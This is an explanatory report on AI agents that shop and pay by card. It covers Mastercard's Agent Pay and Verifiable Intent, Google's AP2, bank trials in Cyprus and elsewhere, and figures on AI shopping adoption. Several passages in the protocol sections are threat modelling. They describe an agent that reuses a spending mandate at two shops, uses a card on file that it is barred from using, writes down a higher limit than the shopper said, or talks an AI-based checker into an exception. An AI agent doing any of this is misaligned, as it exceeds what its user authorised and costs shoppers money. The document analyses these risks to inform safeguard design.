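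The teenagers control little spending. Many of them live on pocket money or pay with a parent's card, and a 14-year-old who wants an AI shopping agent would usually need a parent's permission. Dolejš reports that 44% of Czech parents would let their child have an assistant linked to pocket money, and that most would insist on supervision and clear limits. By 2030 the surveyed teenagers will be between 17 and 22. Many will have their own bank cards, but few will do a household's weekly shopping.

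A single survey cannot show whether teenagers use AI more than their parents because of their age or their generation. They may keep using it more for the rest of their lives, or they may use it more now because they have free time and little money, which makes hunting for discounts worthwhile. In that case, their habits might change once they have jobs. Opinium would have to survey people born in the same years again later to find out.

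### From intention to use

A survey by another polling company, Ipsos (2026), found that for every shopping task, two to three times as many people would consider using AI as already do. If a third to a half of those willing to use the fully AI-run assistant actually did so, 9% to 14% of teenagers would use it, compared with the 27% who said they were willing, and 5% to 8% of parents, compared with 16%. Teenagers' use would then be around the one in ten that Mastercard forecasts for online shoppers, and parents' use would be below it.

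This is only a rough guide. Ipsos compared willingness and use at a single point in time and didn't follow people to see who later used AI, so the ratio isn't a conversion rate. Some of those who would consider it now will do it next year. But considering something is a weaker commitment than being likely to do it, and asking AI for advice is a smaller step than letting it pay.

Many people also answer such questions about products they hardly know. When YouGov asked Americans about AI shopping assistants, soon after the supermarket chain Walmart had launched one called Sparky, only 43% had heard of them before the survey and 14% had used one, so most had to imagine what using one would be like. Most of the teenagers and parents in Opinium's survey must have done the same for an assistant that buys on its own.

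Mastercard's forecast is about routine use, and the Polish results also show a gap between trying AI for shopping and using it routinely. In the previous 12 months, 85% of Polish teenagers had used AI to look up product information, and 64% did so at least once a month, but 17% use it every week to find the best price. For parents, the figures are 72%, 47% and 8%. Part of the drop comes from the change of question, since looking for the best price is a narrower activity than looking up products. Even so, the number of people who have ever used AI to shop would clearly be several times higher than the number who use it every week to find the best price.

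People may also end up using agents more than they say they will. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, expects people to gain confidence by using agents before they let them make payments. A parent who refuses today might agree after an agent has handled twenty grocery orders without a mistake, while an enthusiastic teenager might give up after one wrong pair of shoes. Mastercard could find out which is more common by having Opinium survey the same 13,000 pairs again once some of them have used an agent.

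## How does an AI agent pay with a Mastercard?

Mastercard announced Agent Pay, its system for card payments by AI agents, in April 2025. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that in October Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts the first such payment had gone over the network. Citibank and U.S. Bank customers could already use the system, other American issuers were due to join in November, and Mastercard planned to offer it worldwide in early 2026.

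With Agent Pay, a payment still travels from the shop to the acquirer, the network and the issuer. The system adds a card token that only one agent can use and a way to recognise that agent. A valid token shows that an agent can pay, but not that it is buying what the customer wanted, so Mastercard is also introducing Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the customer authorised.

### Registering the agent

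An agent can't use Agent Pay until Mastercard has certified it. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, lists the requirements. The agent has to confirm who the customer is, get explicit permission to buy, and follow privacy rules. It has to pay with tokens, without handling the card number. It also has to record and pass on exactly what the customer asked for, including quantities and conditions. Mastercard enters certified agents in a registry that shops can consult.

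At this stage the agent also creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign its messages. The public key goes into Mastercard's directory, where shops can fetch it to check the agent's signatures. A thief can easily write a script that uses a well-known agent's name, but can't produce that agent's signature without stealing the private key.

Certification takes place before the agent starts work, so it can't guarantee any particular purchase. If the operator later replaced the AI model inside a certified agent with one that followed instructions less reliably, the agent's signature would still be valid.

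Many legitimate agents will also be missing from the registry. People can run open-source agents such as OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent themselves, and these carry no card network's credentials. Mastercard advises shops not to block them for that reason alone, but to apply the same checks as for any online card payment, such as asking for the card's security code. An order without a signature could therefore come from a customer's own agent or from a card thief, much as it could before Agent Pay.

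### Linking the card

Next, the Limassol shopper who wants running shoes links a card to the agent's platform, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and proves their identity with a passkey. The platform requests a token from the card network, which may limit the token to one use, one shop, a maximum amount or a set period. The issuer can refuse if it doubts that the card belongs to the shopper, as it can when someone adds a card to a phone wallet.

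The shoe shop may already have the shopper's card on file, but the agent isn't allowed to use it, even if it logs in to the shopper's account. If it used that card, the purchase would look to the issuer like an ordinary one by the customer, and the network couldn't apply its controls for agents. Mastercard says the agents manage this restriction themselves and shops don't have to do anything. This is a weak point, because an agent that broke the rule would be hard to tell apart from its owner.

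### At the shop's checkout

When the agent visits the shop's website, it signs its requests using Web Bot Auth. In Mastercard's sample request, the signature covers the website's address and the page. The sample also includes the times when the signature starts and stops being valid, a number that the agent uses only once, and a tag that identifies the type of agent. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its web traffic, fetches the agent's public key and checks the signature.

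Mastercard tells shops to apply their usual bot policy to any request without a signature from a registered agent. The shop should block the request if the signature is false or has expired, if it is valid for more than eight minutes, or if the one-time number has already been used. These last checks stop a criminal from copying a genuine request and resending it.

A legitimate agent can also fail these checks because of a mistake in the shop's software. Mastercard's agents use their own tag, but a sample program in the company's guide accepts only the two tags that Visa's agents use, so a shop that copied it unchanged would turn Mastercard's agents away. The guide's sample request from a Mastercard agent is valid for an hour, so a shop that followed the eight-minute rule would block it. Both mistakes are easy to fix, and the guide recommends leaving the checks to a company such as Cloudflare,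 but shops that write their own software could well make similar ones.

Once the shop has let the agent in, the agent can fill in the ordinary checkout form. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that the agent submits a "Dynamic Token Verification Code", which fits into the standard card fields, so the shop doesn't need a new checkout. The signature in the sample request identifies the agent but doesn't cover the basket, so the shop can't use it to check that the agent is buying the right shoes.

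Shops that connect to agents more closely can also receive data on the purchase, including the basket's contents, the spending limits, how long the permission lasts, and whether the agent is assisting the customer or acting alone. Fourez suggests that shops could use this data as an audit trail when a customer disputes a payment.

### Approval by the issuer

The payment request then goes through the acquirer and Mastercard to the issuer. Because the token belongs to an agent, Mastercard and the issuer can tell that an agent is paying. The token looks like any other card number in the shop's checkout form, so the shop can tell only if it has checked the signature.

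An acquirer that handles several card networks can't yet rely on a common marker for agent payments. EMVCo, the body that maintains technical standards for payment cards, says only that it "may consider" developing one.

The issuer then makes its usual checks and approves or refuses the payment. Knowing that an agent is paying should help it avoid refusing a legitimate payment just because the order came from a data centre. If the token has a €100 limit, a €105 payment should fail, but the issuer has no reason to stop the agent from spending €89 on football boots.

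After the payment is approved, the shop confirms the order to the agent, which can give the shopper a receipt. The card statement shows the shop and the amount. If the shopper says they never asked for football boots, someone has to find out what they did ask for. A chat history held by the agent's operator is poor evidence if the operator may be to blame.

### How Verifiable Intent works

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, having developed it with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. The technical description, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is a draft, version 0.1, which other companies can help develop. The record consists of up to three layers of signed statements:

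- The provider of the card credential, which could be the bank, signs a statement that links the customer's email address and the last four digits of the card to a key on the customer's device. This lasts about a year.
- The customer's device signs what the customer has authorised. This is either a finished basket or a set of limits within which the agent may buy. If it is a set of limits, it also names the agent's public key.
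- If the customer has set limits, the agent signs what it is about to do. It makes one statement about the payment for the card network and another about the basket for the shop. Both last about five minutes.

Each statement contains the key needed to check the one below it. To check a purchase by an agent acting alone, the network first checks the credential provider's signature, which confirms the customer's key. It uses that key to check the limits and the agent's key, then uses the agent's key to check the payment. If anyone changes a limit from €100 to €1,000 after the customer has signed it, the signature no longer matches.

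The agent's two statements also have to refer to the same basket. Both contain a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the checkout details. Changing even one character of those details changes the code. An agent therefore can't use approval for an €89 pair of shoes to buy an €89 gift card.

Each party can check its part of the record without seeing the whole. The network receives the amount, the card and the hash, but not the basket's contents. The shop receives the basket and doesn't need to know the customer's maximum price. This helps the customer, because a shop that knew an agent could spend €100 might raise the price of an €89 pair. In a dispute, the people handling it can combine the parts.

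Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets out who should catch a purchase that breaks the customer's limits. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls signed authorisations "mandates", a term that Verifiable Intent also uses. The agent has to show the payment mandate to the provider of the card credential before it can get a credential to pay with. The provider, and the network if it is involved, compares the payment with the customer's limits. If the payment were €105, which is over the limit, or the shop weren't on the customer's list, the agent would get an error message instead. The shop separately checks that the basket is the one it offered and that the customer's limits allow it.

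AP2 requires ordinary, predictable software to do this checking, even at companies that use AI for other parts of the sale. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and an agent might persuade a checker built on an AI model to make an exception.

Reusing a mandate is harder to catch. Suppose the shopper authorises one pair of shoes for up to €100, and the agent buys a pair for €89 at each of two shops. Each payment is under €100, and only someone who knows about both can see that the total is €178. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but this rule relies on the agent to obey it, while the rest of the protocol is designed not to rely on the agent. The provider of the card credential would have to keep its own count of the payments made under each mandate.

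The same difficulty arises with any budget that covers several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Its fourth order of the month could break the limit even though the card is valid and the shop is not at fault. In a draft released on 1 September 2026, EMVCo proposed shared "Intent Services", where banks, shops and networks could look up what a customer has authorised and whether the permission is still active. EMVCo took comments until the end of that month, and adoption is voluntary. Mastercard expects groceries and subscriptions to be among the first purchases people delegate to agents, so its forecast depends on someone tracking the total spent across orders.

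### The same shoes, bought twice

The Limassol shopper asks the agent for size 42 running shoes costing no more than €100. The agent finds a pair for €89 including delivery, and the shop sends back a signed description of the basket.

If the shopper wants to approve the purchase, a screen shows the shoes, the size, the shop and the price. The shopper unlocks the phone's key with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the basket and the payment. The agent only forwards the signed approval, which lasts about 15 minutes and covers only this purchase. If the shop raises the price to €95 before the order goes through, the basket no longer matches the approval and the shopper has to approve it again.

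A shopper who would rather leave the purchase to the agent uses a fingerprint to approve a set of limits before there is a basket. The phone signs these limits, for instance one pair of shoes from any of three named shops at any price up to €100, together with the agent's public key. If one of the shops later cuts its price from €110 to €89, the agent asks the shop for a signed basket, signs its own two statements and pays, even if the shopper is asleep.

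| | Shopper approves the basket | Agent buys within limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's phone signs | the €89 pair and the payment for it | a €100 limit, three shops and the agent's key |
| Shopper's signature is valid for | about 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent signs | nothing | the basket for the shop and the payment for the network |
| Layers in the record | two | three |
| Price changes to €95 | the shopper has to approve again | the agent can pay |
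| Price changes to €105 | the shopper has to approve again | the payment fails |
| Agent picks size 44 by mistake | the shopper can notice before paying | the shopper may find out when the parcel arrives |

The 30-day maximum would be awkward for some purchases that people might most like to delegate. A shopper who says "replace my running shoes when they wear out" may not need a new pair for six months, and by then the permission will have expired. The agent would have to ask for a new fingerprint every month. A monthly coffee order could have the same problem whenever a delivery slipped by a day or two. The maximum sensibly limits the damage a forgotten permission can do, but it makes the agent less independent than "fully AI-run" suggests.

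### What the record can't prove

A complete record is good evidence that the customer's device authorised certain limits, that a particular agent acted under them, and that the amount and shop were within them. It is much weaker evidence about the product, because in Mastercard's draft, software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and shop, but the product's name, brand, colour and size only "provide informational context".

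A pair in size 44 could therefore pass the automatic checks even though the shopper asked for size 42. The record might help the shopper get a refund, but it wouldn't stop the payment. The shopper could list the exact items the agent may buy, which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows, but would then have to choose the model first, which is most of the agent's work.

The record also can't prove that the agent chose well. If the limits include only a price and a list of shops, all the signatures will be correct even when the agent overpays or picks trail shoes for someone who runs on pavements.

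The limits a customer signs may also differ from what they said. Under AP2, the agent turns the conversation into a set of limits. The shopper may say "about €80, and €100 if they're really good", and the agent may write down €100. AP2 requires the customer to approve the limits on a screen that doesn't rely on an AI model, so the agent shouldn't be able to show one figure and obtain a signature for another. This protects customers who read the screen, but anyone who taps through it without reading still authorises €100.

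The evidence also depends on who signed it. AP2 lets a checker accept mandates signed by an approved agent provider instead of by the customer. In a dispute, such a mandate would show what the provider said its customer wanted, and the provider might have an interest in the outcome. Verifiable Intent is stronger here because the customer's own device signs, but it can't show who was holding the phone if someone else knew the PIN.

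Fourez expects the audit trail to help all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The specification, however, does not cover dispute resolution or compliance with payment law. The audit trail can supply facts, but the card network's rules and the law determine who bears the loss.

Agents may also pay without this record for some time. In March, Mastercard said it would build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay "in the coming months". Its guide for shops still lists it under an "emerging trust layer", and shops that make only the minimum changes in the guide don't have to do anything about it. If nobody checks the basket on such a shop's behalf, that half of the protection is missing. Google is stricter with shops. Its Universal Commerce Protocol covers the exchange between agent and shop, and under the protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a shop that has switched on AP2 must refuse to complete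 an order without a signed mandate.

### Payments between programs

A pair of running shoes is a single, fairly large purchase. An agent working for a business might instead make thousands of tiny ones, such as data lookups at half a cent each. Processing each of these as an ordinary card payment would cost more than the data.

In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines to handle such payments. Mastercard (2026) gives the example of someone opening a flower shop who asks an agent to set up a website. The agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different suppliers, all within one budget. Mastercard's *Powering machine commerce with trust* goes through a similar example with a coffee shop:

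1. The agent finds suppliers and proposes a plan with an estimated cost.
2. The owner approves the plan and sets a spending limit. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, records the authorisation.
3. The agent pays each supplier with digital vouchers that the supplier can check at once, without waiting for a transfer.
4. The suppliers add up their vouchers and submit them together for payment.

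A supplier that sold 2,000 lookups at half a cent each would collect €10 in one payment instead of handling 2,000 card payments. Mastercard guarantees the settlement. The owner can fund the spending with a card, a credit facility or stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Suppliers can choose to receive ordinary money or stablecoins.

In late October, Roberts described a demonstration in which a granola bar maker gives an agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The money pays for advertising space, images, music and a script. Roberts reports that the tool uses x402, an open protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed to let programs agree on a payment method. The buyer and seller can use it with cards or stablecoins.

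Payments between machines could become very numerous without moving the number of shoppers closer to the forecast 300 million, since one business's agent might make a million payments in a week. If Mastercard ever reports how many payments agents make, it will need to count these separately from purchases for consumers.

### Rival protocols

Several other companies have published protocols for agent payments. Some compete with Mastercard's, but others deal with a different part of the purchase, so an agent could use two or three protocols to buy one pair of shoes.

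| System | Main backers | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | registering agents and issuing tokens to them on Mastercard's network |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa | the same on Visa's network, with its Trusted Agent Protocol for recognising agents |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard and Google | the signed record that links the customer's permission to the purchase |
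| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | the mandates for the basket and the payment, and who has to check them |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | how an AI assistant and a shop exchange a basket and complete the checkout |

Visa's system is the closest rival to Agent Pay. According to Mastercard, both certify agents, use tokens and rely on Web Bot Auth to identify agents to shops. A shop can therefore use one piece of software to recognise both companies' agents, as long as it accepts their different tags and checks both directories. In April 2026 Visa began testing Intelligent Commerce Connect with partners including Amazon's cloud business, and planned to make it generally available in June.

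AP2 and Verifiable Intent overlap more than their backers' descriptions suggest. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, describes AP2 as defining what a customer has authorised and Verifiable Intent as proving it. But AP2 can also provide proof, since its mandates are signed too and its specification explains how to use them as evidence in a dispute. The two are at least designed to be compatible, and Google helped to write both.

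Mastercard is less closely tied to the OpenAI and Stripe protocol. In 2025, Fourez listed it among the protocols that shops could use to connect more closely to agents, and said that Agent Pay's framework would be compatible with them. A shop could use the protocol to agree on the basket with an agent, then accept a Mastercard token as payment.

A year later, Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that the industry had expected "ACP", presumably this protocol, to be one of the pillars of agent shopping. He said easy-to-use personal agents such as Meta's Muse had already made that view outdated. An agent that can fill in an ordinary checkout form has less need for a special protocol. Mastercard's no-code method suits such agents well, so Lambert's view also favours the company's own system.

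The companies are also working on common standards. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent to a FIDO Alliance (2026) working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Mastercard and Visa were working with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, to make their protocols work together.

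As of late 2026, the systems are only partly compatible. They share some of the technology for recognising agents and signing permissions, but an agent still has to meet each card network's own requirements. To choose between the Limassol shopper's Mastercard and Visa card, the agent needs certification from both networks and a separate token for each card. According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), probably no single protocol will win, and waiting for one may be the biggest mistake a shop could make.

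## What has been tested in Cyprus?

By 2 June 2026, AI agents had paid with cards from three banks in Cyprus: Alpha Bank Cyprus, Bank of Cyprus and Eurobank Limited. Van de Walle, a Mastercard executive in charge of core payments in Europe, included them in a list he published that day of banks that had completed such payments. Eurobank Limited is the Eurobank group's Cypriot bank. Eurobank Greece is listed separately, and Cyprus Mail's *Eurobank's epistrofi rewards scheme now available to Cyprus customers* (2025) directs customers in Cyprus to Eurobank Limited's website.

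Little else about the Cypriot payments is public. Van de Walle doesn't give their dates, products or prices, or say whose cards the agents used, and the banks don't appear to have published any details. The payments probably took place between early March, when Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first payment by an AI agent, and the start of June. Van de Walle calls the European payments "controlled", which suggests that the banks or Mastercard chose the cardholders. There is no sign that ordinary customers in Cyprus could sign up. The number of payments is also unknown, and a bank would have needed only one to be listed.

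The payments Mastercard has described were much more limited than the headline of a September article in the Cyprus Mail might suggest. Readers could have taken the title, *Cyprus hosts pioneering AI shopping trials as Mastercard tests agentic tech* (2026), to mean that a fair number of people in Cyprus were trying out AI shopping.

### A purchase from Mastercard's own site

Mastercard used the same design for the tests on van de Walle's list. An agent bought something on Priceless.com, Mastercard's site for booking experiences. A company called payOS coordinated the payment, and the cardholder used a passkey to prove their identity.

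In the Hungarian test, the agent recommended a coffee tasting to a user with a Mastercard from OTP Bank, reserved a place and paid the deposit, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Hungary’s First, AI Agent-Initiated Live Transaction* (2026). It paid with a token, and the user confirmed the purchase with a biometric check. The Bizz's *Mastercard and BCR test the first commercial payment via AI agent* reports that an agent in Romania bought an experience on the same site for a customer of the bank BCR, again through payOS.

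The Hungarian payment was a delegated purchase with final approval, since the user confirmed a particular booking. If the Cypriot tests worked the same way, they didn't cover purchases that an agent makes alone within set limits.

Mastercard describes the payments as "live" and "controlled", and the Santander test shows how they could be both. In that test, the agent's payment went through the bank's real payment system, not a test copy, according to Payment Expert's *Mastercard and Santander bring agentic payments into regulated banking*. But Mastercard said that the pilot "does not constitute a commercial rollout at this stage", so "live" describes the system that carried the payment and doesn't mean that Santander's customers could use the service.

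Many people would enjoy choosing a coffee tasting themselves, unlike the chores that Mastercard expects them to delegate first. Buying one can still test whether a payment goes through, but a one-off purchase can't show how an agent handles the repeat orders on which the forecast depends.

Van de Walle's list has 36 entries, two of them Israeli. The tests used the same shop and the same coordinator, so they differed mainly in the bank. Each new test shows that one more bank's systems can approve an agent's payment, but adds little evidence about shops or agents. The number of banks listed for a country doesn't reflect demand there either. Cyprus has three, as many as Germany, which has more than 80 times as many people.

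The tests in Cyprus may not have involved a Cypriot shop. Priceless.com is a global site, so only the card had to be Cypriot. Mastercard described its test in Portugal more precisely. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes agentic transaction with Portuguese card credentials* reports a payment that an agent made at a company event in Lisbon. "Payments with Cypriot cards" would likewise describe the tests in Cyprus better than "shopping trials".

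### Where Cyprus comes in the sequence

Electronic Payments International reports that Agent Pay reached Australia in January 2026, after its American launch, followed by New Zealand in February and then Europe, with the Santander payment.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Country | Bank | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Australia | Commonwealth Bank | bought cinema tickets |
| February | New Zealand | Westpac | made the country's first authenticated agent payments |
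| 2 March | Spain | Santander | made Europe's first live agent payment |
| May | Hungary | OTP Bank | paid a deposit for a coffee tasting |
| 2 June | Cyprus | Alpha Bank Cyprus, Bank of Cyprus, Eurobank Limited | bought from Priceless.com |
| 2 June | Netherlands | ING | made a payment with every part of the chain in Europe |
| June | Finland | Nordea | bought a coffee taster set |
| 23 June | Ukraine | PrivatBank | made the country's first agent payment |
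| 8 July | Moldova | maib, Moldindconbank | made the country's first agent payments |

The Cypriot banks were therefore fairly early, after Santander but before the banks in Ukraine and Moldova, whose payments Mastercard announced in June (Mastercard, 2026) and July (Mastercard, 2026). Van de Walle's list is roughly alphabetical and has no dates, so it doesn't show whether the Cypriot payments came before or after the Hungarian one, or which of the three Cypriot banks went first.

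The Australian test was in one way more demanding than the later ones on Priceless.com, because the agent had to use another company's shop. According to Mastercard, it bought its tickets from Event Cinemas. Mastercard's system can therefore work outside Mastercard's own site, and the company probably chose Priceless.com for Europe because it was convenient. Dozens of banks could try the system there without each having to find a shop that was ready for agents.

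Many of these announcements are about a country's first agent payment. A national first is good publicity for a bank, which also has to check that its own systems work. But another country's first payment on the same site is less useful for judging the forecast than the first refund or the first thousand customers would be.

### The Worldline and ING payment

Van de Walle also described a different kind of test. Worldline, a French company that processes card payments for shops, worked with Mastercard and the Dutch bank ING on a payment in which "all elements of the transaction flow" were based in Europe. Mastercard is American, so the phrase presumably refers to the companies and systems that handled the payment.

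The tests on Priceless.com mainly showed that banks could approve agents' payments. In the ING payment, Worldline showed that a European company on the shop's side could handle them too. A shop in Limassol would need its own acquirer or payment company to do the same before it could recognise agents and process their payments properly.

CX Network reports that the agent in this test found and suggested options, but the customer chose between them and then approved the purchase. The customer could therefore have caught a bad suggestion before any money moved. This is a sensible way to start, but the payment is very little evidence of how well an agent chooses when nobody checks.

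### Visa's tests with Bank of Cyprus

Bank of Cyprus has also tested agent payments with Visa. At a forum in Paris, Visa announced that agents had bought from participating shops using cards from more than 30 European issuers, according to CBN's *Visa and banks across Europe reach the next phase of Agentic Commerce*. The shops included the travel company lastminute.com, the British retail group Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot.

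In these tests the agents browsed products, selected items and started the purchases, within limits the consumer had set. The banks used passkeys to authenticate the payments, as in Mastercard's tests. Visa doesn't say which bank's card was used at which shop, so the Bank of Cyprus card could have been used to buy a flight or running shoes. It also doesn't say how many purchases there were, or whether the cardholders were ordinary customers.

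Visa's tests are closer to everyday shopping than Mastercard's on Priceless.com, because the shops in Visa's tests have their own websites, stock and fraud filters. Sevi Vassileva, who manages Visa's business in Greece, Cyprus, Malta and Israel, said agents were now buying "directly with independent merchants".

These shops were independent of Visa, but they had agreed to take part, and Visa gave them a way to recognise its agents. A shop outside the programme might still block the same agent. None of the four shops that Visa names is Cypriot. The head of lastminute.com, Alessandro Petazzi, called the work "early days".

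Visa's list also includes an "Alpha Bank" but doesn't give its country. This may be the Greek parent of Alpha Bank Cyprus, since CBN, a Cypriot site, highlights only Bank of Cyprus. Bank of Cyprus is therefore the only Cypriot bank that has clearly tested both systems.

At least four other banks and card companies are on both lists: Abanca, Cornèrcard, mBank and Viseca. Testing two systems takes resources, but it makes sense while nobody knows which agents customers will use or which cards those agents will accept. Taking part in a test is also a much smaller commitment than offering the service to every customer, so Bank of Cyprus's presence on both lists shows interest in agent payments more than confidence that they will become popular.

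### What the payments leave untested

The tests show that an agent can pay with an existing bank's card over the existing card network, and that the bank can approve the payment knowing an agent is making it. This wasn't certain beforehand, because a bank's fraud checks could have refused an order from unfamiliar software, or the passkey might not have worked with the agent's checkout. If payments like these had kept failing, Mastercard's forecast would have looked very doubtful.

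The tests show that AI agents can make payments, which the forecast depends on, but they don't show how many people will want them to. The tests would probably have gone just as well if only three million people were going to use agents in 2030.

Shops are a large gap in the testing. Mastercard runs Priceless.com and wanted the test to succeed, so it had no reason to block its own agent there. The shoe shop in Limassol might block the agent as a bot, or have a confusing checkout, an out-of-date stock list or delivery charges that appear only on the last page. Any of these could stop an agent that can book a tasting on a site prepared for it.

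The published account of the Hungarian test ends with the deposit. People may later want a deposit back because they fall ill or the organiser cancels. A fuller test would have cancelled the booking and tracked the refund to the card, to show whether the agent or the customer has to request it and whether it still arrives if the agent's token has expired. With shoes, the customer also has to return a parcel, and the shop has to match it to an order that software placed.

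Fraud is hard to study with a few payments by chosen cardholders. Thieves had little chance to take part, and card fraud is rare enough that even a few hundred honest purchases wouldn't show how common it would become. Banks could attack their own tests, for example with a fake shop or a stolen phone, but Mastercard's account of the European payments doesn't mention any such attempts. Without them, successful payments show that the system accepts a cardholder's agent, but not whether it would block an agent used by a thief.

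The number of payments also affects how well reliability can be judged. Suppose each of the 36 banks and card companies on van de Walle's list made one payment, and all 36 worked the first time. Even if one agent payment in 20 normally failed, there would be about a 16% chance of that result. At that failure rate, a customer whose agent paid twice a week would have about five failed payments a year, probably enough to make some people give up. The real record could also be worse, because the list includes only banks that completed a payment and leaves out any failed attempts.

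The tests did not measure demand. The cardholder in a demonstration doesn't have to find the service, decide whether to trust it or come back the following week. A Cypriot bank could measure demand by offering a few thousand customers agent payments for grocery orders, and counting how many linked a card and how many were still using the agent three months later. Mastercard would learn more about its forecast from those counts, even if they were low, than from another successful payment on Priceless.com.

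### When could customers in Cyprus use it?

As of early December 2026, neither Mastercard nor any of the three banks seems to have announced a date for a public launch in Cyprus.

The cards are probably not what is holding up Agent Pay in Cyprus. Van de Walle writes that all Mastercard issuers in Europe are "enabled at a network level" for it, which would include Cypriot banks that haven't announced a test. The Paypers reports that Paulo Raposo, Mastercard's country manager in Portugal, said cards there were technically ready and only commercial deployment remained. The same may well be true of cards in Cyprus.

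However, that one step includes nearly everything a customer would notice, and it can come years after the card is ready. The Limassol shopper needs an agent that is available in Cyprus and accepts the card, a bank that lets customers link their cards to the agent, and shops where the agent can buy things the shopper wants. The bank also needs staff who know what to do when the shopper calls about the wrong shoes.

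Cyprus doesn't look unusually slow, since banks in larger countries have also been cautious. Santander planned to extend its tests before considering a wider launch, according to Payment Expert. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Rabobank complete first AI agent payment in the Netherlands* reports that the Dutch bank Rabobank also completed a test but gave no timetable for offering the service to consumers.

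Panagiotis Polydoros, Mastercard's manager for Greece, Cyprus and Malta, spoke at a forum the company held in Athens on 22 October. Economy Today's *Mastercard Innovation Forum 2026* (2026) reports that executives from four Greek banks, including Alpha Bank and Eurobank, discussed agents that could make purchases and pay bills for customers. The article lists more ordinary priorities for Mastercard in Greece, including a rewards programme, cash withdrawals at shop terminals and wider use of Click to Pay, which simplifies online checkout. Plans for Cyprus may differ, but the list doesn't suggest that Mastercard was about to launch agent payments there.

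Most recently, Visa extended its Agentic Ready programme in mid-November to shops, payment service providers and acquirers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026). The programme, which began with banks, now also helps these businesses prepare for purchases by agents. If Cypriot shops and their acquirers join, Bank of Cyprus could repeat its test at a local shop.

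## How many people buy through AI agents now, and what do other forecasts say?

The first large-scale evidence on shopping agents comes from the US Black Friday sales of late November 2026, which ran from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. A large share of online shoppers got advice from AI, but AI placed only a tiny share of their orders. No comparable figures seem to exist for Cyprus.

### Shoppers who ask an AI and buy for themselves

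The software company Adobe tracks visits to American shopping sites. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), visits from people who clicked a link in an AI chat service or AI browser rose by 91% in a year, to almost fifteen times the level of two years earlier. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy something than people who came from social media, email, paid search and other sources, up from 17% a year earlier.

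Each visit from an AI source also brought in 103% more revenue. If these visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase, the average purchase must have been about 18% larger, so most of the extra revenue came from the higher likelihood of buying. The sales don't fully explain this. Sugue (2026), in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*, reports that in September Adobe found visitors from AI sources were 90% more likely to buy.

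The AI didn't necessarily persuade these shoppers. Someone who has spent half an hour asking a chatbot about running shoes arrives at the shop with a pair in mind, while someone who tapped on a picture in a social media feed may just be curious. Adobe's release doesn't give AI's share of all visits, and a 91% rise could take that share from 1% to about 2%, or from 10% to about 19%.

Surveys give a better idea of how many people take AI's advice. In July, PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026) put the share at nearly half. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 69% of American consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, mostly to find deals, compare prices and summarise promotions. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that over half of shoppers used AI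 that day to choose what to buy. Fewer people started their shopping with AI that week, and The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) puts their share at one in five.

The largest sums come from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to shops. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online spending worldwide in the week to Cyber Monday 2026, or 21% of the total, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026). Techzine's *Salesforce sees AI agents generating record sales during Cyber Week* explains that the 2025 figure, 20% of orders, included personalised recommendations and customer service. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* lists changing delivery addresses and starting returns among the tasks that shops' agents carried out. A shopper who found, chose and paid for a coat on their own could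 perhaps still count as influenced if the shop's website had recommended it.

Shops often can't tell how many of their sales come from AI. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants had seen signs of AI shopping, but that none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently trace an AI-driven visit to a purchase.

### Purchases that agents complete

Forter, a fraud prevention company, uses a much narrower measure in *Agentic BFCM* (2026). It counts an order only if an agent handled everything from finding the product to paying for it. These are delegated purchases, although Forter doesn't separate those the customer approved from those the agent made alone.

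Between 26 and 30 November, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't publish the number of these orders or their share of all orders, so the number may still be small. For example, if agents placed 100 orders in the 2025 season, they placed 19,700 in those five days.

*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports a figure from the payment company Stripe: agents placed $20 million of orders through it from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' orders were equal to about 0.05% of that total. Their share of this year's total would be smaller if Stripe has grown.

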